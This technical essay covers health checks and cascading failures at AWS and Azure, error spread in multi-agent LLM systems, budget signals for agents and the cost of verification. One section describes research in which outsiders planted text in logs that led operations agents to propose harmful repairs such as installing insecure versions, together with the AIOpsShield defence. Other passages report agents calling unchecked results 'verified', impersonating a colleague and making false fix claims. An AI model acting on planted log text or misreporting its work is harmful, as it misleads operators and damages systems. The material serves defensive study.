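Suppose ten servers share the traffic equally, each at 80% load. If health checks wrongly remove two, the other eight must run at 100% to carry the same traffic. If they remove a third server, the remaining seven would each have to run at 114%, which is impossible.

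The trouble starts before that point. In a simple mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random, the average response time is

$$T = \frac{s}{1 - \rho},$$

where $s$ is the time needed to process one request and $\rho$ is the load. If a request takes 20 milliseconds to process, the average response takes 100 milliseconds at 80% load and 180 at 89%, the load after one removal. At 100% the queue grows without limit. A health check with a timeout will then start to fail on servers that are slow only because of the earlier removals. The first two removals were mistakes, but the later checks correctly report servers that can't keep up, and removing those makes things worse. This is a cascading failure, in which the response to one fault causes further faults.

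Huang and colleagues describe a real case in Azure's storage service. One data server was badly short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that assigned data to servers. The program kept sending data to the server until the server crashed. Rebooting didn't add capacity, so it crashed again. A failure detector eventually detected the repeated reboots and took the server out of service, which increased the load on the others, and more of them failed the same way. Azure's monitor overstated server health and AWS's understated it, but in both cases the automatic response overloaded the remaining servers.

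AWS engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 AM by turning off the load balancers' automatic failover based on health checks. All available healthy capacity returned to service, and the connection errors ended. Until engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, the load balancers would not have moved traffic away automatically if a zone had really failed. That risk was probably worth taking while the checks were doing more harm than the failures they were meant to catch.

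Other automatic repairs were harder to undo. Because of the failed checks, they terminated machines used internally by Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' code, when replacements were hard to start. Redshift, a data analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired but couldn't launch new ones. That left some customers' databases unusable until 4:05 AM on 21 October, well after the main outage ended.

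#### Limiting what a check can do

AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover. In the ten-server example, a limit of one removal would keep nine servers running at 89%, even if the checks wrongly failed all ten. But if two servers had really crashed, the load balancer could remove only one of them, and about one request in nine would go to the other and fail.

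The number of simultaneous failures is useful evidence of their cause. If one server in ten fails its check, the fault is probably in that server. If all ten fail within a minute, they probably have a common cause, such as a power cut or a fault in the program doing the checking. A test from a separate network could help tell these two causes apart.

The outage also showed that a fallback in AWS's Support Center covered only one kind of failure. AWS had designed the Support Center to bypass a subsystem that supplies account data if that subsystem failed to respond successfully. During the outage the subsystem responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't activate and legitimate customers couldn't open support cases. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found the same weakness in language models.

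### When one agent's report is another's input

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failed vending-machine run showed how a single agent can build on its own false statements. In a group of language-model agents, an agent can also build on false statements from others. For example, one agent may search the web, another may write a program from the results, and a third may report that the program works. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three cases, in which the agent receiving a message passes on an error, corrects it, or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

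The comparison with AWS has limits. A health check runs again within seconds or minutes, and a later pass can reverse an earlier failure. A sentence such as "the tests pass" has no expiry time, and other agents can copy or paraphrase it until its origin is hard to find. But unlike a load balancer, an agent can read the surrounding evidence and question the claim.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far one false claim spreads. They planted it in groups of agents and counted an agent as having adopted it if its output repeated the claim or relied on it, leaving out cases where the agent rejected it. They compared four ways of connecting the agents and fitted a simple model to the results:

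| Arrangement | Chance that one agent passes the claim to another in a round | Chance that an agent drops the claim in a round | Agents relying on the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, around a hub | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Layered, in stages | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Layered, with links within stages | 85% | 2% | 82% |
| Decentralised | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

The decentralised groups had the lowest chance of passing the claim between any two agents, but nearly all their agents still ended up relying on it. An agent in such a group can receive the claim from several others. With a pass-on rate $\beta$ and $k$ senders who have adopted the claim, the model puts the chance of adoption in one round at

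$$1 - (1-\beta)^k.$$

For $\beta = 0.37$, one sender has a 37% chance of persuading an agent, and four have an 84% chance. The model treats the four attempts as independent, although all four messages may derive from the same mistake. If they do, an agent that counts them as four separate confirmations makes a further mistake.

Agents rarely dropped the claim, which helps to explain why it persisted, much as the EC2 backlog did after DynamoDB recovered. But Xie and colleagues planted the error, so these figures don't show how often agents make such mistakes unprompted. The final column counts agents that relied on the claim, not tasks that failed because of it.

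#### Errors in runs that failed on their own

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied errors that nobody had deliberately introduced. They examined the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure, then looked for later evidence against it and any response to that evidence.

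The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which then acted on it. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

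An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, such as by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only 4 removed part of it. When agents made a new plan, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop came back in a different form. Similarly, Azure's reboots failed because they restarted the server without adding capacity.

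Agents also have trouble interpreting missing replies. Wang and colleagues describe a run from another dataset, in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent couldn't tell from the missing reply whether Alex was slow to answer or had never received the question, but it could have found out by checking who it had sent the message to.

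The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent noticed the evidence, corrected the error and succeeded. The 7 in 68 figure therefore doesn't show how often agents use contradicting evidence in general. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and the paper reports no comparison with human annotators using the same method. Nearly all the runs touched no shared or outside system, so they provide little evidence about damage such as the loss of PocketOS's database.

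Another result, which doesn't depend on the annotation, comes from a text search of 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system with a lead agent and several specialists. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request, which crashed the lead agent and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators blamed an agent other than the lead in 21 of those 25. Huang and colleagues report the same confusion at Azure, where a storage or network fault could crash a virtual machine and the monitor attributed the failure to the machine itself. A group of agents needs a way to report a crash that can't be mistaken for an answer.

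#### Which agents pass an error on

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the researchers had inserted an error. They used three Qwen models in six arrangements and measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed. They then combined these measurements to predict how the error would affect the final answer.

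As a simplified example, suppose three agents in a row each pass on 80% of any change in their input. About 51% of the original change reaches the end. If one agent checks its input well enough to pass on only 10%, about 6% reaches the end. A careful agent can therefore protect the agents after it, as long as the error doesn't reach them by another route.

The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the outcome directly. Giving retrieved documents to an agent chosen by this method raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and token use by 16%. The baseline used no documents at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent. The measured effects are changes in content, as scored by another language model, and such changes don't necessarily make the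 final answer wrong.

An agent that receives only a summary such as "PASS" has little to check. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten reports in which agents in one working system said they had fixed a problem. For 40% of the claims about code, a search did not find both the named fix and a place where the program used it. Ten claims from one system are too few to estimate a general rate, and a fix that passes this search might still not work. But the search needed only the code, so another agent could have run it before relying on the report.

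## Designing the signals an agent receives

Harness developers can give an agent more information than a bare "PASS". One of the simplest additions is a count of the resources the agent has used and has left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, tested how much such a count helps.

### Budget Tracker

Most of the experiments used agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each agent had a search tool and a tool for opening pages, and could use each up to 100 times per question. Budget Tracker adds a short block of text after every tool result, showing the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The plain agent had the same limits but never saw these numbers.

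Budget Tracker's prompt also advises the agent to explore broadly while it has at least 70% of its calls left, to run one focused search at a time below 30%, and to use almost nothing below 10%. Liu and colleagues compared agents that had both the count and the advice with agents that had neither, so the results don't show the effect of the count alone.

On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. Across three 2025 models and three sets of questions, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. They were larger on two other kinds of work, customer service for a simulated shop and the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified:

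| Task and model | Limit (tool calls) | Calls the plain agent used | Plain agent's score | Score with Budget Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 15.6 | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 6.3 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 6.6 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 46.0 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
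| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 53.6 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

On software repair tasks with a limit of 50 calls, the agent without Budget Tracker used 46 calls on average, so the limit must have cut off many runs, probably before the agent had submitted a repair. With Budget Tracker, the agent used the same number of calls on average and solved one and a half times as many problems.

On the web questions, the plain agent instead searched too little. It ran only 14 of its 100 searches on average, then stopped because it believed it had an answer or was stuck. Nothing in its context showed that most of its budget remained.

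On customer service tasks, raising the limit from 30 calls to 50 changed nothing for the plain agent, which came nowhere near either limit. With Budget Tracker, the same change raised the number of tasks the agent solved in all four attempts from 33 to 41 out of 114, even though it still averaged fewer than seven calls. The change mostly affected the budget the agent was shown. The improvement may be chance, but it would also be expected if a model works differently when it sees that more calls are available.

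#### BATS

Liu and colleagues built a larger method, BATS, around the same count. The agent first separates the clues in a question that can suggest candidate answers from those that can only confirm one, and it keeps a checklist of what it has tried. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model check the answer against each clue and consider the remaining budget. The model then accepts the answer, continues with the same approach, or switches to a new one. After accepting an answer, BATS still uses the remaining calls for new attempts, then a language model picks the best of the accepted answers.

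These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. The last column divides the cost per question by the accuracy.

| Method | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | about 50 cents |
| Plain agent | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | about 79 cents |
| Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | about 53 cents |
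| BATS | 100 | 24.6% | about $1.10 | about $4.50 |

BATS nearly doubled the plain agent's accuracy at eleven times the cost. The paper's claim that BATS is cheaper compares it with majority voting, which means running the plain agent many times and taking the most common answer. On the Chinese-language questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer got more than 37% right for about 23 cents per question, while majority voting needed over 50 cents to come close to that accuracy.

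BATS had an accuracy of 18.7% on BrowseComp when it stopped at the first answer the model accepted, and 24.6% when it used the rest of the budget, so some of the accepted answers must have been wrong. A model's verdict on its own answer is another proxy, and BATS gets part of its accuracy from not relying on the first verdict.

### Showing, hiding or misstating the limit

Budget Tracker's gains can be reconciled with the Devin case, in which a model rushed because it believed it had little context left, and with Anthropic's later advice not to show Claude Fable 5 a countdown. If the web agents used their budgets much as the plain agent did, they spent most of each run with over 70% of their calls left, and the prompt told them to use those spare calls. Devin's sessions, by contrast, ran until the context window was full. Liu and colleagues also scored only the final results, so their agents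 may have rushed near the end of some runs and still done better on average.

Hiding the limit keeps the model from overreacting to it. This does little harm when the harness can handle an overrun, for example by compacting the history when the window fills, but it does a lot of harm when reaching the limit ends the run. In the software repairs, the agent that couldn't see its 50-call limit scored 18.6 points lower, though part of that gap may come from the advice.

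A developer can also state a limit that is higher than the real one, which is in effect what Cognition did for Devin. The model stops hurrying, but any plan it bases on the false figure is unsound. Suppose an agent that has to understand and repair a large program believes it has 1 million tokens, when the harness will stop it at 200,000. If it knew the real limit, it would read only the files it needed. Instead, it might reasonably read 180,000 tokens of code first, and the harness would then stop it in the middle of the repair. If it divided its supposed budget equally among five other agents, it would allot each of them 200,000 tokens, which is the real limit for the whole job.

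This worked for Devin because its harness shortens long histories, so reaching the cap did not end the work. A harness cannot extend a company's bank balance or a client's deadline in the same way. The agent may also discover the real limit, for instance in an error message, and then have reason to doubt the harness's other figures.

The harness can get some of the same benefit honestly by stating the real limit and explaining what will happen when the agent reaches it. It can also openly reserve part of the budget, for example "45 calls for the work and 5 for saving it". Or it can wait to warn the agent until most of the budget is gone, but a late warning can't help an agent that has already started something too large to finish. If reaching the limit ends the run, giving the true number with an explanation seems like the best default. If the harness can handle the limit without ending the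 run, leaving the number out is reasonable.

### Making a reading worth trusting

A remaining-call count is dependable because ordinary software keeps it. Software should also keep any other count it can, because models estimate the size of their own transcripts badly and, as Liu and colleagues observed, often underestimate what they have consumed. A harness can also track what an agent has seen. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of agents for defending computer systems, notes that the software running them already records which items each session's queries returned. The software could therefore reject an action against a target that the agent never looked up.

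The usefulness of an outside counter depends on what it counts. Liu and colleagues limited tool calls, partly because it is often impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance. But they also allowed up to 150,000 characters per page, so one call could use very few tokens or tens of thousands.

The harness has to enforce a limit by refusing calls that exceed it, because a model that is shown the limit can still misread it or decide that its task justifies an exception. The harness also has to enforce limits on what an agent may do. In PocketAgents, even a misled agent can request only actions from an approved list, in a fixed format. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harness for cloud engineering that checks the agent's identity and permissions, isolates it, and limits retries. In tests, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure.

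A list of approved actions can permit an action that is wrong for the current situation. "Restart the server" belongs on most such lists, but a rule that permits it will do so even when the server is healthy and the monitoring is at fault.

Each reading should also include its time and scope. An agent that reads "Disk on database server 2, 91% full at 14:02" can see whether the reading is for the wrong machine or an hour old, which it can't tell from "Disk 91% full". Including what is normal also helps. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents that diagnose faults, gives an example from an online shop. The cart service's log contained 609 messages about refused connections to the inventory service. A similar message had appeared 43 times in the period before the incident, so one such message proves little. But the log's routine messages about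 successful stock lookups had fallen from 3,205 to zero. With these counts side by side, a small model traced the fault to the inventory service in a single call.

Labels of this kind take up tokens, and agents don't always make good use of them, as the tests with timestamps showed.

#### Effects, shared faults and gaps

A tool that changes something should return the resulting state as well as confirm that it ran the command. After a deployment, for example, it should report "3 of 5 copies running the new version" in addition to "request accepted". This builds the read-after-write check into the tool, so the check happens even if the agent doesn't run one itself. Someone still has to choose which effect to check, and the obvious one may not be enough, since five running copies don't prove that a customer can log in. The tool also has to wait for the effect to appear or report that it hasn't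 appeared yet.

A second signal is useful to the extent that it can fail separately from the first. Suppose two sensors are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once in

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$$

of cases. If four-fifths of each sensor's errors come from a power supply that they share, both are wrong in at least 4% of cases, which is sixteen times as often. Their agreement then proves much less than it seems to.

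*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) applies this idea to monitoring data. It suggests comparing the events a program sent with those the analysis software received, because a mismatch can reveal loss or tampering on the way. It also suggests checking whether one source supplies most of the evidence. If 90% of the failure reports about a tool come from one customer, they amount to little more than one opinion. Independent signals will sometimes disagree, though, and the rule for settling the disagreement can be wrong, as when Hakuto-R's software rejected a correct altimeter reading.

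Finally, the harness needs a rule for missing readings. A blank field could mean zero, "not measured" or "no permission to look", and *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that models often fill such gaps with invented values. Returning "unknown" with a reason removes the ambiguity but doesn't settle what to do next. Software that treats a missing health reading as a failure may remove working servers, as AWS's load balancers did, while software that treats it as healthy keeps sending work to any that have failed. The rule should therefore depend on the action. An agent can keep reading files when its disk figure is missing, but it should not delete a volume when the environment field is blank.

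### Signals that an outsider can write to

All these measures mainly address honest mistakes. Operations agents, which diagnose and repair faults in computer systems, face another problem because some of the text they read comes from the systems' users. These agents work from logs (text records of events), measurements such as processor load, and traces, which follow a request from one service to the next. When someone mistypes a username, for example, the login service may log it exactly as typed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud providers are right to record such text faithfully, but that every program reading the log then receives text written by a stranger.

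Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider with no special access could use this to mislead an operations agent. They ran three demonstration applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking system) that had no real faults. They paired two agent designs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and tried to lead the agents to three kinds of harmful repair, such as replacing a program with an older, insecure version. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials.

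In about nine out of ten trials, the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. GPT-4.1 in the more elaborate agent design did somewhat better but still failed 82% of the time. Another language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 they checked by hand. Both agent models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

A human reviewer might have missed the mistake. In one example from Pasquini and colleagues, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the false diagnosis. The detail was true and not public, so it made the explanation more convincing. The researchers also tried three general filters for malicious text. Two caught nothing, and the third caught 15%.

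#### Removing the outsider's text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, relies on the regular structure of monitoring data. Before the agent goes into service, the defenders send harmless marked text through the application and find every field where it appears. Software then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12" before the agent reads them. The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. Human operators can still read the original contents.

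When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. To test whether the defence impaired ordinary diagnosis, they gave an agent 12 tasks involving genuine faults, three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the agent never solved five of the tasks under either condition, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any harm. The method must also remove useful information when the user's text causes the fault. If a service crashes whenever a name contains an unusual character, replacing the name with "User#12" hides that character from the agent.

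The protection covers only the fields that the defenders found, and it may fail on records with no regular structure. It does not block other routes of attack, such as a malicious tool. The test also used the original attacks, not new ones designed with the defence in mind.

No independent test of AIOpsShield seems to have appeared since. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the original result without adding to it. *LogJack* (2026) tested more general protections and found that input filters from three large cloud providers and an open-source project all failed on manipulated logs.

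*Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends separating the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies, shortening the client's text, and marking it for the model as data, not instructions. This keeps information that AIOpsShield would discard, but the model still reads the client's text, so the protection depends on the model heeding the marking. Whichever method a developer chooses, a list of permitted actions enforced outside the model is a useful second barrier. An agent that can't install software won't do so in response to a false diagnosis, although a person who trusts the diagnosis still might.

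### Diagnosing honest faults

Operations agents also misdiagnose faults when nobody is trying to deceive them. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes an agent that often left some available files unread and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found.

Bi and colleagues measured accuracy with current models on RCAtlas, their benchmark of 90 faults from eight public datasets. Each case includes monitoring data from the incident and from a normal period before it, and the agent has to name the component at fault from a median of 29 candidates. The table gives the share of cases in which the first answer was right. The ranges cover different methods, and results for methods that use a language model are averaged over three mid-priced models.

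| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 5.5% |
| Statistical and causal methods | 6–39% |
| Published diagnosis agents with designed procedures | 16–53% |
| Simple harnesses that let the model choose how to investigate | 65–77% |

With stronger models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the simple harnesses reached 74–87% accuracy. Even the best combination of model and harness identified the wrong component in roughly one case in eight. More reasoning effort changed accuracy by a few points at most and took up to seven times as long.

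The designed procedures lost mainly because they set in advance what the model would read. One of them never opens the logs if the procedure it selects has no step for them, so it can't find a fault that shows up only there. Filtering an agent's signals too early creates the same problem, and a summary that leaves out the decisive line does as much harm as a false reading. Filtering out text written by outsiders also carries this risk, which is a reason to replace only the fields they control.

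Real incidents are probably harder to diagnose than the cases in RCAtlas. Bi and colleagues left out cases with several faults at once and cases where their checks found no trace of the fault in the data. The benchmark also requires an agent only to identify which component failed, not to explain why.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven mostly older models could identify both the faulty component and the type of fault, using 754 faults. On one of the two test applications, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but got both right in only 68%. On the other, it solved nearly nine in ten of the easy and medium faults and none of the hard ones, which mostly concerned performance. The best model on those hard faults solved 29%.

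The researchers also recorded whether each agent had gathered the evidence its diagnosis needed. In one case, a service could reach none of its servers because it was looking for a label that the servers lacked. An agent could guess this after reading the service's settings, but to confirm it, the agent also had to read the servers' labels. On the first application, GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33% of all cases, or about half of the cases it diagnosed correctly.

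An operator can't tell from an agent's answer alone whether it diagnosed the fault soundly or made a lucky guess. An agent that accepts a plausible explanation without confirming it is also a security risk, because it is easier to mislead with planted text. A harness could refuse to carry out a repair until the transcript contains the checks that would confirm the diagnosis, but it is hard to know which checks those are. Wang and colleagues had annotators work them out for each fault, with the cause already known, and still revised 9.4% of the results after review.

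## When a direct check is worth its cost

Even when a developer knows which check would confirm a belief, running it uses tokens, time or money. Whether the check is worth running depends on how likely the belief is to be wrong, how much harm acting on it would cause, and how good the check is.

### The basic rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the belief is false, and $L$ the loss from acting on it in that case. An agent that acts without checking has an expected loss of $pL$.

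A check costs $c$ and detects a false belief with probability $d$. If the belief is true, the check may still raise a false alarm, with probability $f$, and the needless halt then costs $A$. An agent that stops when the check fails and goes ahead when it passes has an expected cost of

$$c + p(1-d)L + (1-p)fA.$$

The three terms are the check itself, the false beliefs it misses, and the needless halts. Checking is better when this total is less than $pL$, which simplifies to

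$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,A.$$

Here are two examples with invented figures:

| | Listing a folder before moving irreplaceable files into it | Recounting tokens before reading a short file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the belief is false | 2% | 5% |
| Loss from acting on a false belief | $5,000 | 5 cents |
| Chance that the check detects it | 99% | 100% |
| Cost of the check | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0% |
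| Cost of a needless halt | $10 | $10 |
| **Expected loss prevented** | **$99** | **0.25 cents** |
| **Expected cost of checking** | **11 cents** | **1 cent** |

Listing the folder would be worthwhile even if the folder were missing only once in 45,000 times. Recounting the tokens isn't worthwhile, because if the file doesn't fit, the harness compacts the history and the agent reads the file again. But if the next step is a $3 job that would be lost when the window fills, recounting is worthwhile because it costs one cent and prevents an expected loss of 15 cents.

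*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the memory is the same in both cases.

A direct check can have harmful side effects. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider a health app that surveys its users to learn how they are doing. The researchers assume that measuring can worsen later outcomes, and show that it can still be worthwhile overall. Asking the user a question is also a check. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent's questions and warns that too many of them annoy people.

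### Checks that cannot help

A check's detection rate depends on what caused the false belief. Listing a folder may detect 99% of the errors caused by a failed command, but none of those caused by being connected to the wrong computer, because the listing comes from that computer too. If four in five errors have the second cause, the overall detection rate is about 20%. If all of them do, the check is useless. Gemini CLI's listing of the source folder was also useless.

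A weak check can also do harm if the agent overrates it. After a pass, the chance that the belief is still false is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

If a belief has a 10% chance of being false and a check with no false alarms finds no error, an agent that thinks the check detects 99% of errors will put the remaining risk at about 0.1%. If the check really detects 20%, the risk is about 8%, and the agent may do something it would have avoided had it known the real risk.

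Even an accurate check is useless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) proves this for an agent that doesn't know whether its tools are working properly, when the same action is best either way. It also proves that finding out never makes the agent's expected result worse, leaving aside the resources the check uses.

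A check is useful only if the agent changes its plan when the check fails. Wang and colleagues show that checking reduces the expected loss of the planned action by zero on average, so scoring checks by that reduction is a mistake when designing a harness. Suppose a belief has a 10% chance of being false and a check is right 90% of the time. The check passes 82% of the time, leaving a 1.2% risk that the belief is false, and fails 18% of the time, leaving a 50% risk. The average risk is still 10%.

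### Declining without checking

The basic rule compares checking with acting, but an agent can also decline to act. In the folder example, acting without checking has an expected cost of $100, declining $9.80, and checking $1.11, so checking is still best. Checking may not be best when the stakes are high and the check is unreliable.

Wang and colleagues' model gives declining a fixed cost. With the same 10% risk and 90% reliable check, a price of 5 cents for the check and a cost of $1 for declining, the expected costs are:

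| Loss if the belief is false | Act unchecked | Check and follow the result | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.24 | $1.00 | Act |
| $20 | $2.00 | $0.43 | $1.00 | Check |
| $100 | $10.00 | $1.23 | $1.00 | Decline |

The agent should act without checking if the potential loss is below about $2.56, run the check if the loss is between $2.56 and $77, and decline if it is above $77. At $100, the expected loss is $1.22 even after the check passes, which is more than the cost of declining. Higher stakes therefore don't always justify another check of the same quality. The agent may need a better check, or a person may need to decide.

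Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that examines an agent's proposed action before the harness carries it out. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending messages. The agent stored facts in its memory, the researchers changed some of those facts in the environment, and the agent then proposed an action based on what it remembered.

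| Policy | Cases in which a harmful action went ahead | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| AMV-Guard, non-adaptive version | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard allowed few actions because two-thirds of those proposed were harmful, but it allowed all the safe ones. Checking everything still allowed harm, probably because some facts had no available check and some checks were unreliable. The table excludes cases where the agent had misunderstood its task. When the researchers included these and other planning errors, 7% of AMV-Guard's runs caused harm.

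The program also had to consider checks in pairs. Sending a message may depend on both the right contact and a working phone connection, and confirming only one of them can leave too much risk to go ahead. When the program estimated the value of each check separately, it approved only 17% of the safe actions. When it looked two checks ahead, it approved 100%.

The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. AMV-Guard let a harmful action through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 19% when the agent always acted, but it also reduced task completion from 35.5% to 28%. Checking everything reduced task completion to 11%.

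### How old a reading can be

If the state changes at random at an average rate $\lambda$, a reading of age $t$ still holds with a probability of at least

$$e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This is a lower bound because the state may change and then change back. If the state changes once every 100 minutes on average, $\lambda$ is 0.01 per minute. A correct reading then has at least a 90% chance of still being right after 10 minutes, and 55% after an hour.

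This gives the basic rule a $p$ of at most $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. If an action could lose 20 cents, a perfect check that costs 2 cents is worth making first once the risk passes 10%, which takes about ten and a half minutes. If the action could lose $20, the threshold is 0.1%, and the agent should check again after six seconds.

### How often to check

Sometimes an agent relies on a belief continuously, as when it keeps sending work to a server it believes is healthy. If the belief is wrong, it causes harm $h$ every minute until the next check.

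If the agent checks every $T$ minutes, checking costs $c/T$ per minute. When $\lambda T$ is small, there is rarely more than one change between checks, and that change is about equally likely to come at any moment. It therefore goes unnoticed for $T/2$ minutes on average, the same figure that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives for faults in equipment under regular inspection. The total cost per minute is

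$$K(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}.$$

To find the lowest cost, set the derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \frac{\lambda h}{2} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}.$$

For $c = 0.02$, $\lambda = 0.01$ per minute and $h = 1$ per minute, the best interval is $\sqrt{0.04/0.01} = 2$ minutes.

| Interval | Cost of checks per minute | Cost of wrong beliefs per minute | Total |
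|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 2 minutes | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 4 minutes | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 10 minutes | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.052 |

The two costs are equal at the best interval. This interval grows with the square root of the cost of a check, so a check that costs four times as much should run half as often. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only a quarter, so rough estimates are often good enough.

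The formula fails when the state changes too quickly. With $c = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and $h = 1$, it also gives 2 minutes, but a reading then stays correct for only a minute on average, so each check saves about 1, which is less than $c$. Counting the checks themselves, an agent that checked every two minutes would lose about 1.57 a minute, compared with 1 a minute if it were wrong all the time. It should either not rely on the belief at all or use a check with a lower $c$.

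An agent should check more often if its checks sometimes miss changes, provided that each check has an independent chance of detecting the change. If a check misses half of all changes, a change goes unnoticed for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval in the example falls from 2 minutes to about 1 minute 10 seconds. Repeating the check does not help if the same fault hides the change every time.

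Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. If a system fails once an hour on average and each save pauses the work for one second, it should save every 1.4 minutes.

Choosing the interval between saves is harder when errors are detected late. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the interval should then be at least as long as the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that the delay barely affects the best interval if errors are rare. The second conclusion seems more convincing, because a two-minute delay loses two minutes of work however often the system saves. Saxena and colleagues' formula counts the delay only in whole intervals, so it adds no lost work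 for a two-minute delay once the interval is longer than two minutes.

### Changes between the check and the action

Even a fresh check can be out of date if the state changes before the agent acts. If the state changes once every 100 minutes on average, a model that takes 30 seconds to write its next command has a 0.5% chance of acting on outdated information. Checking again shortens the time between check and action but doesn't eliminate it, and an attacker can time a change to fall within it.

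Lilienthal and Hong (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) studied this problem, which programmers call "time-of-check to time-of-use", in language-model agents. They built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks and tried three remedies: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and combining the check and the action in one tool. Together, these reduced the share of runs with the vulnerability from 12% to 8%. A later review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes follow-up work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents.

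A combined tool shortens the gap between the check and the action but doesn't close it if the two are still separate steps. The system that holds the state has to perform both as one atomic operation, so that nothing else can change the state in between. For example, an agent reads a stock record marked as version 17, then sends the database an update that sets the stock to 4 only if the record is still at version 17. If another program has changed the record, the update fails and the agent reads the record again. AWS's address records needed this kind of comparison.

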